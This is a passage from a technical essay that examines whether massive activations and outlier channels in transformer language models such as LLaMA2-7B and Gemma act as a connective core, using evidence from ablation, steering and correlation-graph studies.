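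### Are these massive activations?

The subtitle of *Embracing Anisotropy* refers to massive activations, but the values at topic words in channel 334 meet only one of Sun and colleagues' two thresholds: they exceed 100, but not 1,000 times the median. Roh and colleagues compare the channel with the mean across channels, 1.17, but their figures also limit how low the median can be. All 2,304 channel averages sum to about 2,696, of which the top 500 account for 1,155, and the 500th is 1.19. For the remaining channels to make up the total, the median must be at least 0.66, so the value of 147 at "biology" is at most about 220 times the median. The ratio at a single token is probably lower still, because positive and negative values cancel when averaged over tokens, which makes the channel averages smaller.

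Only the value at the start-of-text marker, 2,043.9, could qualify as a massive activation. It would need a median of about 2 or less at that token, and Owen and colleagues did find massive activations in the base version of this model. But the value is the same in all four questions that Roh and colleagues print, and it can't depend on the question because the marker can attend only to itself. Channel 535 is also the same at the marker in all four questions, at 932.1, and is no higher than about 15 at other tokens.

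Channel 334 therefore contains a probable massive activation that carries no information about the text, along with smaller values that vary with the topic. Because the channel is large at nearly every token, it is an outlier feature as *LLM.int8()* defines the term. Many of the other selected channels are not extreme in any sense. The tenth channel in biology averages 11, and the hundredth averages 1.9, less than twice the mean.

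Zeroing the top-scoring channel lowered Gemma's accuracy by 11.4 points on average. When that channel is 334, zeroing it removes the spike at the marker, the large average at every other token and the topic signal all at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the topic signal alone. Losing the spike by itself probably does serious harm, since removing it badly damaged the base model in the test by Owen and colleagues. A control by Roh and colleagues gives better evidence of subject-specific content. They zeroed the third-ranked channel for the subject being tested and, separately, the third-ranked channel for a randomly chosen other subject. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points in the first case and 1.9 in the second. At the fifth rank, the drops were 3.4 and 1.9.

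### Steering the selected channels

Steering means adding a fixed vector to the hidden state while a model runs. Roh and colleagues computed the average hidden state over questions that the model answered correctly, and subtracted the average over questions that it got wrong. Calling the difference v, they added

h′ = h + α · (m ⊙ v)

where α sets the strength and the mask m is 1 for the selected channels and 0 for the others. Steering every channel raised Gemma's accuracy by 1.51 points on average, and steering only the selected ones raised it by 3.09. The selected channels did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18.

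Most of this advantage comes from how Roh and colleagues chose the settings. For each subject, they reported the best result over all the settings they tried, measured on the same 50 questions. The selective method had 50 settings to pick from (ten strengths times five channel-set sizes), while steering every channel had only 10. They also reported results with the number of channels fixed across subjects, which makes the comparison fair.

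| Channels steered | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.47 |
| 200 | 1.61 |
| 300 | 1.86 |
| 400 | 1.86 |
| 500 | 2.07 |

The largest remaining advantage is 0.56 points, or about a quarter of a question per 50-question subject. Using 100 channels still works as well as using all of them, which is notable, but the MMLU experiments include no comparison with randomly chosen channels, so they don't show whether the selection matters. In a separate test, steering the selected channels changed the model's refusal rate far more than steering random ones did.

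### Large values in queries and keys

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, studied a different object under a similar name. Mingjie Sun, the first author of the 2024 paper on massive activations, is one of the team. They looked at the query and key vectors that each attention head computes from the residual stream, and measured the size of entry d in a head's queries over a whole text:

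M_d = √(Σₜ Qₜd²)

The sum in M_d runs over all tokens t, and an entry counts as massive if M_d is more than five times the average over the head's entries. Because the definition uses this sum and has no absolute threshold, these entries resemble outlier features more than massive activations. They are present from the first layer, before the step-up block of a model like LLaMA2-7B produces a massive activation. Jin and colleagues found them in the queries and keys of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, but not in the value vectors, and not in GPT-2 or OPT.

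The models that have them all use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which tells an attention head how far apart two tokens are. RoPE groups the entries of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, pair j contributes

|qⱼ| · |kⱼ| · cos(φⱼ + (m − n)θⱼ), with θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d)

to the attention score, where φⱼ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation and d is the number of entries. With 128 entries, the first pair turns by 57 degrees per token and the last by less than a hundredth of a degree. Over 1,000 tokens the last pair turns by under 7 degrees, so it hardly registers distance and mostly compares content. The large entries cluster in these slow pairs. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same division of labour in models that rotate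 only some of the entries, where the unrotated ones match content regardless of position.

Jin and colleagues then replaced the largest entry in each query and key while the model read the prompt, but not while it wrote the answer. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent. The first four tests depend on information in the prompt, and the other five ask for facts the model learned in training.

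| Test | Intact | Largest entries replaced |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.9 | 4.0 |
| Algebra, multiple choice (AQUA) | 53.5 | 9.7 |
| Finding a key hidden in a short text | 100 | 9.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 95.4 | 11.0 |
| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| Facts about sports | 95.0 | 74.5 |
| Facts about art | 93.5 | 64.0 |
| Facts about technology | 92.5 | 74.9 |
| Facts about celebrities | 95.0 | 73.0 |

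They conclude that the large entries matter much more for using the context than for recalling facts. The contrast is large and recurs in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, but some of it may reflect general damage to the model. Guessing whether a film review is positive or negative would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 11 per cent suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. On the same test, its perplexity rose to about 80 and its text became highly repetitive. A damaged model can also fail at school mathematics for many reasons, because it takes several steps of written reasoning, while a question about a city needs only a one-word answer.

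The test with conflicting information is more convincing because removing the large entries improved the models' scores, which general damage would not be expected to do. Jin and colleagues told the models, for example, that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, and then asked whether it was in the United States. The intact models were right about half the time. The models without the large entries did clearly better, apparently because they ignored the false statement and relied on what they had learned in training.

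These results don't show whether the large entries vary with the text. The mean that replaced them was taken over the whole table of queries or keys, whereas Sun and colleagues used the mean of the same entry across texts. Using the table-wide mean removes c along with δ, much as zeroing does, and in Llama-3-8B the two replacements had nearly the same effect. The results would look the same if a head needed a large constant in a slow pair to attend over long distances, which is possible.

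### How the definition decides the answer

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) uses "outlier dimension" for a single weight that changes abnormally during fine-tuning. The table sorts the objects by how researchers select them, because the selection method largely determines what they find.

| Object | Selected for | Does the value carry content? |
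|---|---|---|
| Massive activation (Sun and colleagues) | one value, about 1,000 times the median | hardly any |
| Last-layer outlier channel (Macocco and colleagues) | an extreme median over many texts | little; mostly a fixed push |
| High-variance channel (Rudman and colleagues) | variance across sentences | yes, after fine-tuning, in some models |
| High-scoring channel (Roh and colleagues) | average size on one subject | yes, at ordinary tokens |
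| Large query or key entry (Jin and colleagues) | size relative to its head | not tested |

A rule that requires a channel to be extreme in at least half of all texts favours channels with a large c. A rule based on variance across sentences excludes constant channels, so the channels it finds will almost inevitably respond to the sentence. Comparing subjects, as Roh and colleagues do, reveals differences between them even in a channel whose average is much larger than those differences.

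Variance can also be high for a channel whose values are the same in every text, if it is calculated across different token positions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large activations in the middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance. If one channel of LLaMA2-7B is 2,556.8 at the first token of a 100-token text and zero at the rest, its standard deviation over the tokens is 254, compared with about 0.5 for an ordinary channel, even if the pattern is identical in every text. Measuring δ requires comparing the same position across texts.

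By that comparison, the value of a massive activation at the first token gives later blocks almost no information about the text. Its location can still be informative in models that also have spikes at punctuation. A super weight is fixed after training, so it can't carry content itself, but it can shape what passes through its channel. Of the three kinds, only outlier features have good evidence of carrying content, though the evidence for the last layer points mainly to a fixed preference for common words. A channel can belong to two kinds at once, and what it carries then depends on the token. For example, channel 334 of Gemma-2-2B-it is constant at the start-of-text marker and varies with the topic at every other token.

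## Whether these units meet the tests for a connective core

The four tests apply only to massive activations and outlier features, because a super weight is a connection, not a node. The table gives the results.

| Test | Massive activations | Outlier features |
|---|---|---|
| Many parts write to the unit and many read it | One or a few writers, many readers | Many readers, unknown number of writers |
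| The units have dense links to one another | They appear together because they share a trigger | Unknown |
| The unit varies with the text, and later parts respond | The value hardly varies, though its location can | Yes, in some models |
| Removing it breaks the exchange between parts, and no constant repairs the damage | A constant repairs the damage | No clean test |

The results for massive activations come mostly from Llama models. The outlier features column has gaps because experiments are missing, so it should not count for or against the idea that these units work as hubs.

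### Many readers and few writers

All channels in a transformer have the same wiring, so an edge between its parts has to represent influence, and the result depends on how influence is measured.

The most direct test is to measure how much each block changes a unit. In most of the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced, one or two early blocks write the massive activation, and later blocks typically add 1 per cent of it or less. RMSNorm, which rescales the vector before the next block receives it, makes those additions matter even less. In LLaMA2-7B, the average spike is 2,556.8 in one channel and −1,507.0 in the other. If a middle block adds 1 per cent to the larger value, the rescaled vector turns by about a quarter of a degree. If it instead adds 1 to an ordinary channel of the same token, the next block receives a change of about 0.02. Once the spike is in place, later blocks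 can therefore pass almost nothing to each other through that token.

This calculation ignores RMSNorm's learned factors. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that these factors are tiny in the spike channels. If so, the spike token's ordinary channels make up a larger share of what later blocks receive, and some information could pass through them, though not through the massive activation.

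The route into the step-up block is also narrow, because it runs largely through the single gating channel that Mao and colleagues identified. The readers are far more numerous and include every block between the step-up and step-down blocks and, through attention, almost every later token. Massive activations therefore fan out widely, as Shanahan describes, but they don't funnel in signals from many sources.

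An outlier feature is large at many tokens, so more blocks might contribute to it. Elhage and colleagues found that outlier channels need many blocks to share the same axes, which also suggests this. The test requires changing the output of one block at a time and recording how far an outlier channel moves in later layers, which nobody has done.

### How one token can create a club

Neuroscientists often build a network from recordings of activity instead of from anatomy, linking two brain regions if their activity rises and falls together. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did the same with language models in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. They treated the tokens of a text as successive moments and computed the correlation between each pair of "neurons" in a layer. The number of neurons they list for a layer equals the width of the residual stream, so their neurons are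 what other researchers call channels.

Massive activations can distort such a graph. Suppose two channels have the values A and B at the first token. At the other tokens of a text of n tokens, both vary around zero with standard deviation s, and their correlation there is ρ. Over the whole text, their correlation is approximately

r ≈ (AB + nρs²) / √((A² + ns²)(B² + ns²))

For the two spike channels of LLaMA2-7B, with s = 0.5 and n = 1,000, ns² is 250, while A² is about 6.5 million and B² about 2.3 million. The correlation r is −0.9999 whatever the value of ρ. The first token alone produces this correlation. Without it, r becomes ρ, which could be zero.

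The effect reaches well beyond the spike channels. If a channel has value x at the first token and is otherwise unrelated to a spike channel, the absolute correlation between them is about x/√(x² + ns²). This is 0.5 for x = 9 and 0.95 for x = 45.7, the tenth-largest value that Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded in one hidden state of this model. Every channel with a large value at the first token would therefore join a densely linked club, even if the members were unrelated at the other 999 tokens.

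A rich-club study would compare this club with random networks, and the result depends on how those networks are made. If we shuffle each channel's values across tokens separately, the spikes no longer coincide, so the random networks lack the club and the real one looks significant. Rebuilding the graph without the spike tokens is a much better control. If the links survive, they reflect something that happens throughout the text.

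Spike channels also need not have a high degree in such a graph. A typical channel with a first-token value of 0.5 would correlate with them at only about 0.03, so each spike channel would have a few very strong links and thousands of negligible ones. Zheng and colleagues define an edge's weight as the correlation itself, and the two spike channels of LLaMA2-7B have opposite signs, so a link of −1 between them could raise or lower their degree depending on how one adds up the edges.

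A connective core requires that a change in one unit alters another, which is a stronger link than correlation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the spike channels have nearly the same trigger direction, so one block switches them all on together. This shared cause makes their values move together even if none of them affects another. The spike channels do influence each other in one way, through the denominator of RMSNorm. Zeroing the larger spike in LLaMA2-7B changes the next block's input in the other spike channel from −32.5 to −64. But the larger spike affects every ordinary channel of that token through the same denominator, so these links form a star around it, whereas a core is a set of units with dense links to each other.

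### What a constant can convey

The mean-ablation results settle both remaining tests for massive activations. The model works as well with the average value as with the actual one, so the variation makes no detectable difference to later blocks, and a constant is an adequate replacement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the resulting vectors as implicit parameters of the model. A parameter stays the same for every input, and these numbers differ from ordinary weights mainly in that the model computes them again for each text.

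*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) makes the same claim in its title and cites Gu and colleagues, who describe attention sinks as learned key biases.

In symbols, the measure of information flow that Deco and colleagues used on brains is

flow(X → Y) = I(Y′; X | Y) / I(Y′; X, Y)

X and Y are the past activity of two regions, Y′ is the future activity of the second, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The bar means Y is already known. If X is constant, the numerator is zero, however much damage removing X does.

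The location of a spike can still vary, as it does for the second spike token of LLaMA2-7B. With 4,096 possible positions, this location conveys at most log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits per text. Models with spikes at many kinds of punctuation could convey more. Later layers may not use this information, since attention can find a full stop without a spike. One could test this by moving the average spike from the full stop to the word before it and checking whether the predictions change.

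Outlier features do better on the information test, because some of these channels vary with the label or the topic. The replacement test has not been run on them, because most removal experiments set outlier channels to zero, and Li's clamping to the median also deleted any spike at the first token. Replacing a channel's value at each token position with its average for that position would keep the spike and show how much the rest of the variation matters.

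### Hub neurons that researchers chose by their links

Zheng and colleagues ranked channels by degree in the correlation graph before removing them, which avoided the circularity in the search for critical neurons.

Zheng and colleagues built the graphs from about 10,000 web texts per model, each 256 to 1,024 tokens long. In two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they averaged the graphs and picked the 50 channels with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of the 50 were also hubs in the graph of every text. They compare this to the brain's intrinsic network, a pattern of connections that persists across tasks. Spikes at the first token would also produce a stable set, since massive activations occur in the same channels in every text.

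They then set 1 per cent of the channels to zero at every token in a middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models, which is about 9 channels in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. They measured accuracy on MMLU, which has four answers per question. Removing random channels lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Removing the most active channels lowered it by at least 20 per cent, and removing the hubs lowered it by far more in every model.

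| Model | Fall in accuracy after removing hubs (%) | Original accuracy if the model fell to guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8 | 82.8 |

The falls are almost certainly relative to each model's original score. In a separate experiment on the 1.5B model, Zheng and colleagues removed the quarter of channels with the lowest degree and reported a drop of 11.73 per cent, to an accuracy of just over 51 per cent. If that drop is relative, the model started at about 58 per cent. If it is in percentage points, the model started at about 63 per cent, and the 57.5-point fall from removing the hubs would have left it at about 5 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

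The last column of the table gives each model's starting score, calculated by assuming that the model was guessing after its hubs were removed. These scores rise with model size, as expected, and the figure for the 1.5B model agrees with the estimate of 58 from the other experiment. Removing the hubs therefore seems to have reduced all five models to guessing. If so, the larger models' scores fell further because they started higher, which does not show that those models depend more on their hubs.

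The hubs may include the spike channels, but this is harder to establish. As written, the correlation formula covers every token from the first, including the one where massive activations occur, so any channel that is large there gains strong links. But there are between 9 and 51 hubs, and the models that researchers have examined closely have only a handful of spike channels, so most of the hubs must be other channels.

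The most active 1 per cent of channels probably includes the spike channels, because a spike of 2,556.8 at one token in 1,000 adds about 2.6 to a channel's average magnitude, which is about 0.4 for an ordinary channel. If so, removing the most active channels and removing the hubs may both have deleted the spikes, and the extra damage from removing the hubs would have come from other channels. If the hubs contain no spike channels, the experiment gives no evidence about massive activations. Comparing the hub channels with each model's known spike channels would settle which case applies, as would ranking the channels again without the first token.

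Replacing a channel with zero causes a separate problem, because it removes the channel's average as well as its variation. Zheng and colleagues selected hubs by correlation, which subtracts each channel's average and so depends only on how the channels vary. The damage from zeroing a hub might therefore come from losing its average, which did not affect its selection. There is even reason to expect little harm from losing a hub's variation, because the channels correlated with it carry much of the same signal.

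Elsewhere in the study, Zheng and colleagues fixed single channels of Qwen2.5-0.5B at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and found one channel whose value changed answers to science and engineering questions 3.57 times as much as answers to social science questions. A small extension of that experiment, fixing the hubs at their averages, would show whether these channels exchange information or merely supply a constant value that the network depends on.

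Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, also removed what they call a core. They fine-tuned six models on several languages, scored each weight by its value times its gradient, and zeroed the top 1 per cent of the weights that mattered across languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The models' internal vectors also predicted the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* less well, and the correlation between predicted and recorded activity fell by an average of 60 per cent.

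This core has little in common with Shanahan's. A weight times its gradient is a first estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, so Cui and colleagues chose the weights by how much damage they expected removing them to do. The collapse confirms that the estimate works. Since the method never examines links between parts of the model, it can't show that these weights connect anything.

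### Lesions in a simulated brain

Deco and colleagues chose candidate regions by information flow and then tested them with lesions, using stricter controls than most ablation studies of language models. For each of seven tasks and for rest, they looked for a set of regions with dense links to each other, high incoming flow and low outgoing flow. Eight regions, including the left precuneus and the right hippocampus, belonged to the set in every condition, and Deco and colleagues identify them as the brain's global workspace.

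For comparison, they computed the anatomical rich club, which depends on wiring alone. Only two of its ten regions were in the workspace. If wiring is a poor guide to function in a brain, where regions differ greatly in their connections, it can't be expected to reveal hubs in a transformer, where all channels have the same wiring.

They could not remove regions from living people, so they fitted a computer model to the resting data and removed the regions there. The fitted model's flows correlated with the real ones at about 0.6. That correlation fell by 0.28 when they deleted the ten regions in the resting set, and by 0.16 when they deleted randomly chosen regions outside it. Deleting outside regions with high incoming flow also lowered the correlation by 0.16, so a region's incoming flow does not fully explain the damage.

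Deco and colleagues measured how much losing some regions changed the flow between the regions in the model. Studies that remove massive activations from language models usually measure perplexity or accuracy, which would also get worse if the parts kept exchanging information and only the final step failed. The closest measurement for massive activations is the mixing score of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. They found that tokens mixed less in the layers where the spike was present.

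One striking similarity is that both kinds of network fail suddenly as their parts are gradually removed. Removing four regions of the set did no more damage than removing four others, but removing five did. Qin and colleagues saw a similar threshold in their critical neurons, and the life-cycle study found one in the massive activations of Pythia-410M. Sudden failure is weak evidence for a shared organization, though, because any system with spare capacity behaves this way, and in a language model the shared denominator of RMSNorm would be enough to cause it.

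The brain simulation has a correlation of only 0.6 with the real flow, which leaves much of that flow unexplained. Deleting a region removes its average activity along with its variation, so the lesions can't distinguish a region that integrates information from one that provides steady support. A transformer is easier to test than a brain because researchers can both delete a unit in the real network and replace its activation with a constant.

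Earlier simulations of the brain had shown that choosing nodes by degree can miss important ones. Researchers compared the rich club with a set of "binding nodes", chosen for how well they bind information over time, and found that losing the binding nodes harmed integration more. Almost half of the binding nodes were in the rich club, and the others had few connections.

### A workspace that is small and varied

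In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published evidence for a different candidate in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. To find them, they computed how a small change in a middle layer affects the final layer, averaged the effect over positions in about a thousand texts, and translated the result into words. They call the states that consist of a few such directions the J-space. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

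The J-space has nearly the opposite profile to a massive activation. About 25 of its directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance of the activations, whereas the spike channels of LLaMA2-7B hold nearly all of their token's squared length. The J-space also changes with the text. When a list changed from animals to colours, the colours displaced the animals within a few words, which resembles the competition for limited space that Shanahan expects of a core. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model reported rugby.

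When the strongest of these directions were suppressed most heavily, accuracy fell to near zero on questions that need two reasoning steps the model does not write out, while multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. Removing a massive activation from LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, destroys even ordinary next-word prediction, as one would expect if every computation depended on the same constant input.

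The researchers also tested transmission by switching off the 1 per cent of attention heads that best copy J-space directions from token to token. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the strongest J-space words remained, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off random heads from the same layers. The model's top next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. This test comes closer to measuring the exchange between parts of the model than any removal of a massive activation has.

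Their other evidence for broadcasting is weaker. Feed-forward blocks amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but the calculation that defines these directions already includes those blocks' effects, so some extra amplification is almost inevitable. The paper acknowledges that its method captures only concepts that fit in a single token, and that a transformer has no clean equivalent of the brain's recurrent loops or separate specialist processors. If the claim holds up, it suggests that activation size is a poor guide for finding a core.

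### The case for calling spikes hubs

The spike's wide reach is not enough to make it a hub. In LLaMA2-7B, the spike is present in most of the 32 layers, and nearly every later token attends to it. But each weight matrix also takes part in processing every token, and nobody calls a weight a hub for that reason. In Shanahan's theory, a hub's reach matters because the hub can carry different messages.

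The damage caused by removing these units is only weak evidence that they form a connective core, because replacing the spike with its average does much less damage. The damage also varies a great deal between models.

The best argument that these units form a connective core is their role in controlling attention. The share of attention that the spike token receives varies with the query, so a head can contribute almost nothing at one word and attend normally at the next. Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret attention sinks as a learned gate whose effect depends on the text. If the spike helps determine which heads contribute and when, it seems to act somewhat like a core that admits one coalition of processes and excludes the others.

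However, the decision depends on the query, which each head compares separately with the fixed reference that the spike token provides. The spike doesn't carry one head's results to another. The argument also fits attention sinks better than massive activations, because the tanh model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained had more sinks than the ordinary model but hardly any spike.

Models with explicit gates do well without spikes, but this is weaker evidence against the hub reading than it looks. Spikes could still be hubs in the models that have them, even if a transformer doesn't need them. Only experiments on a finished model show what its spikes do, so replacing a spike with its average is much more informative than training a different model.

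### Three meanings of "artefact"

Researchers who reject the hub reading often call massive activations artefacts, a word with several meanings. One is a numerical error that would disappear if computers stored numbers more precisely. Evidence from Elhage and colleagues on outlier channels, and from Qin and colleagues on sudden collapse, is against this explanation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues mention larger rounding errors as a possible consequence of the spikes when a model runs.

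"Artifact" can also mean an avoidable by-product of a design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use it this way when they call the joint occurrence of spikes and sinks "largely an architectural artifact of modern Transformer design". Their training runs support this, because several changes to normalization or attention removed most of the spike without worsening perplexity. Their claim is about where spikes come from and leaves their function open. A by-product could still become a hub if the rest of the network learned to exchange information through it.

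The third meaning is a by-product that the trained network has come to rely on. Sun, Canziani and colleagues write that a model exploits spikes but does not strictly require them. This is true of the architecture, since a similar model can be trained without spikes, but the weights Meta released for LLaMA2-7B can't predict text once the spikes are removed.

The difference matters when compressing or editing a finished model. Rounding the spikes in LLaMA2-7B to zero would ruin the model, even though they are artefacts in the second sense. Replacing them with at most four stored numbers would do no measurable harm, provided the model could still identify which tokens should receive them.
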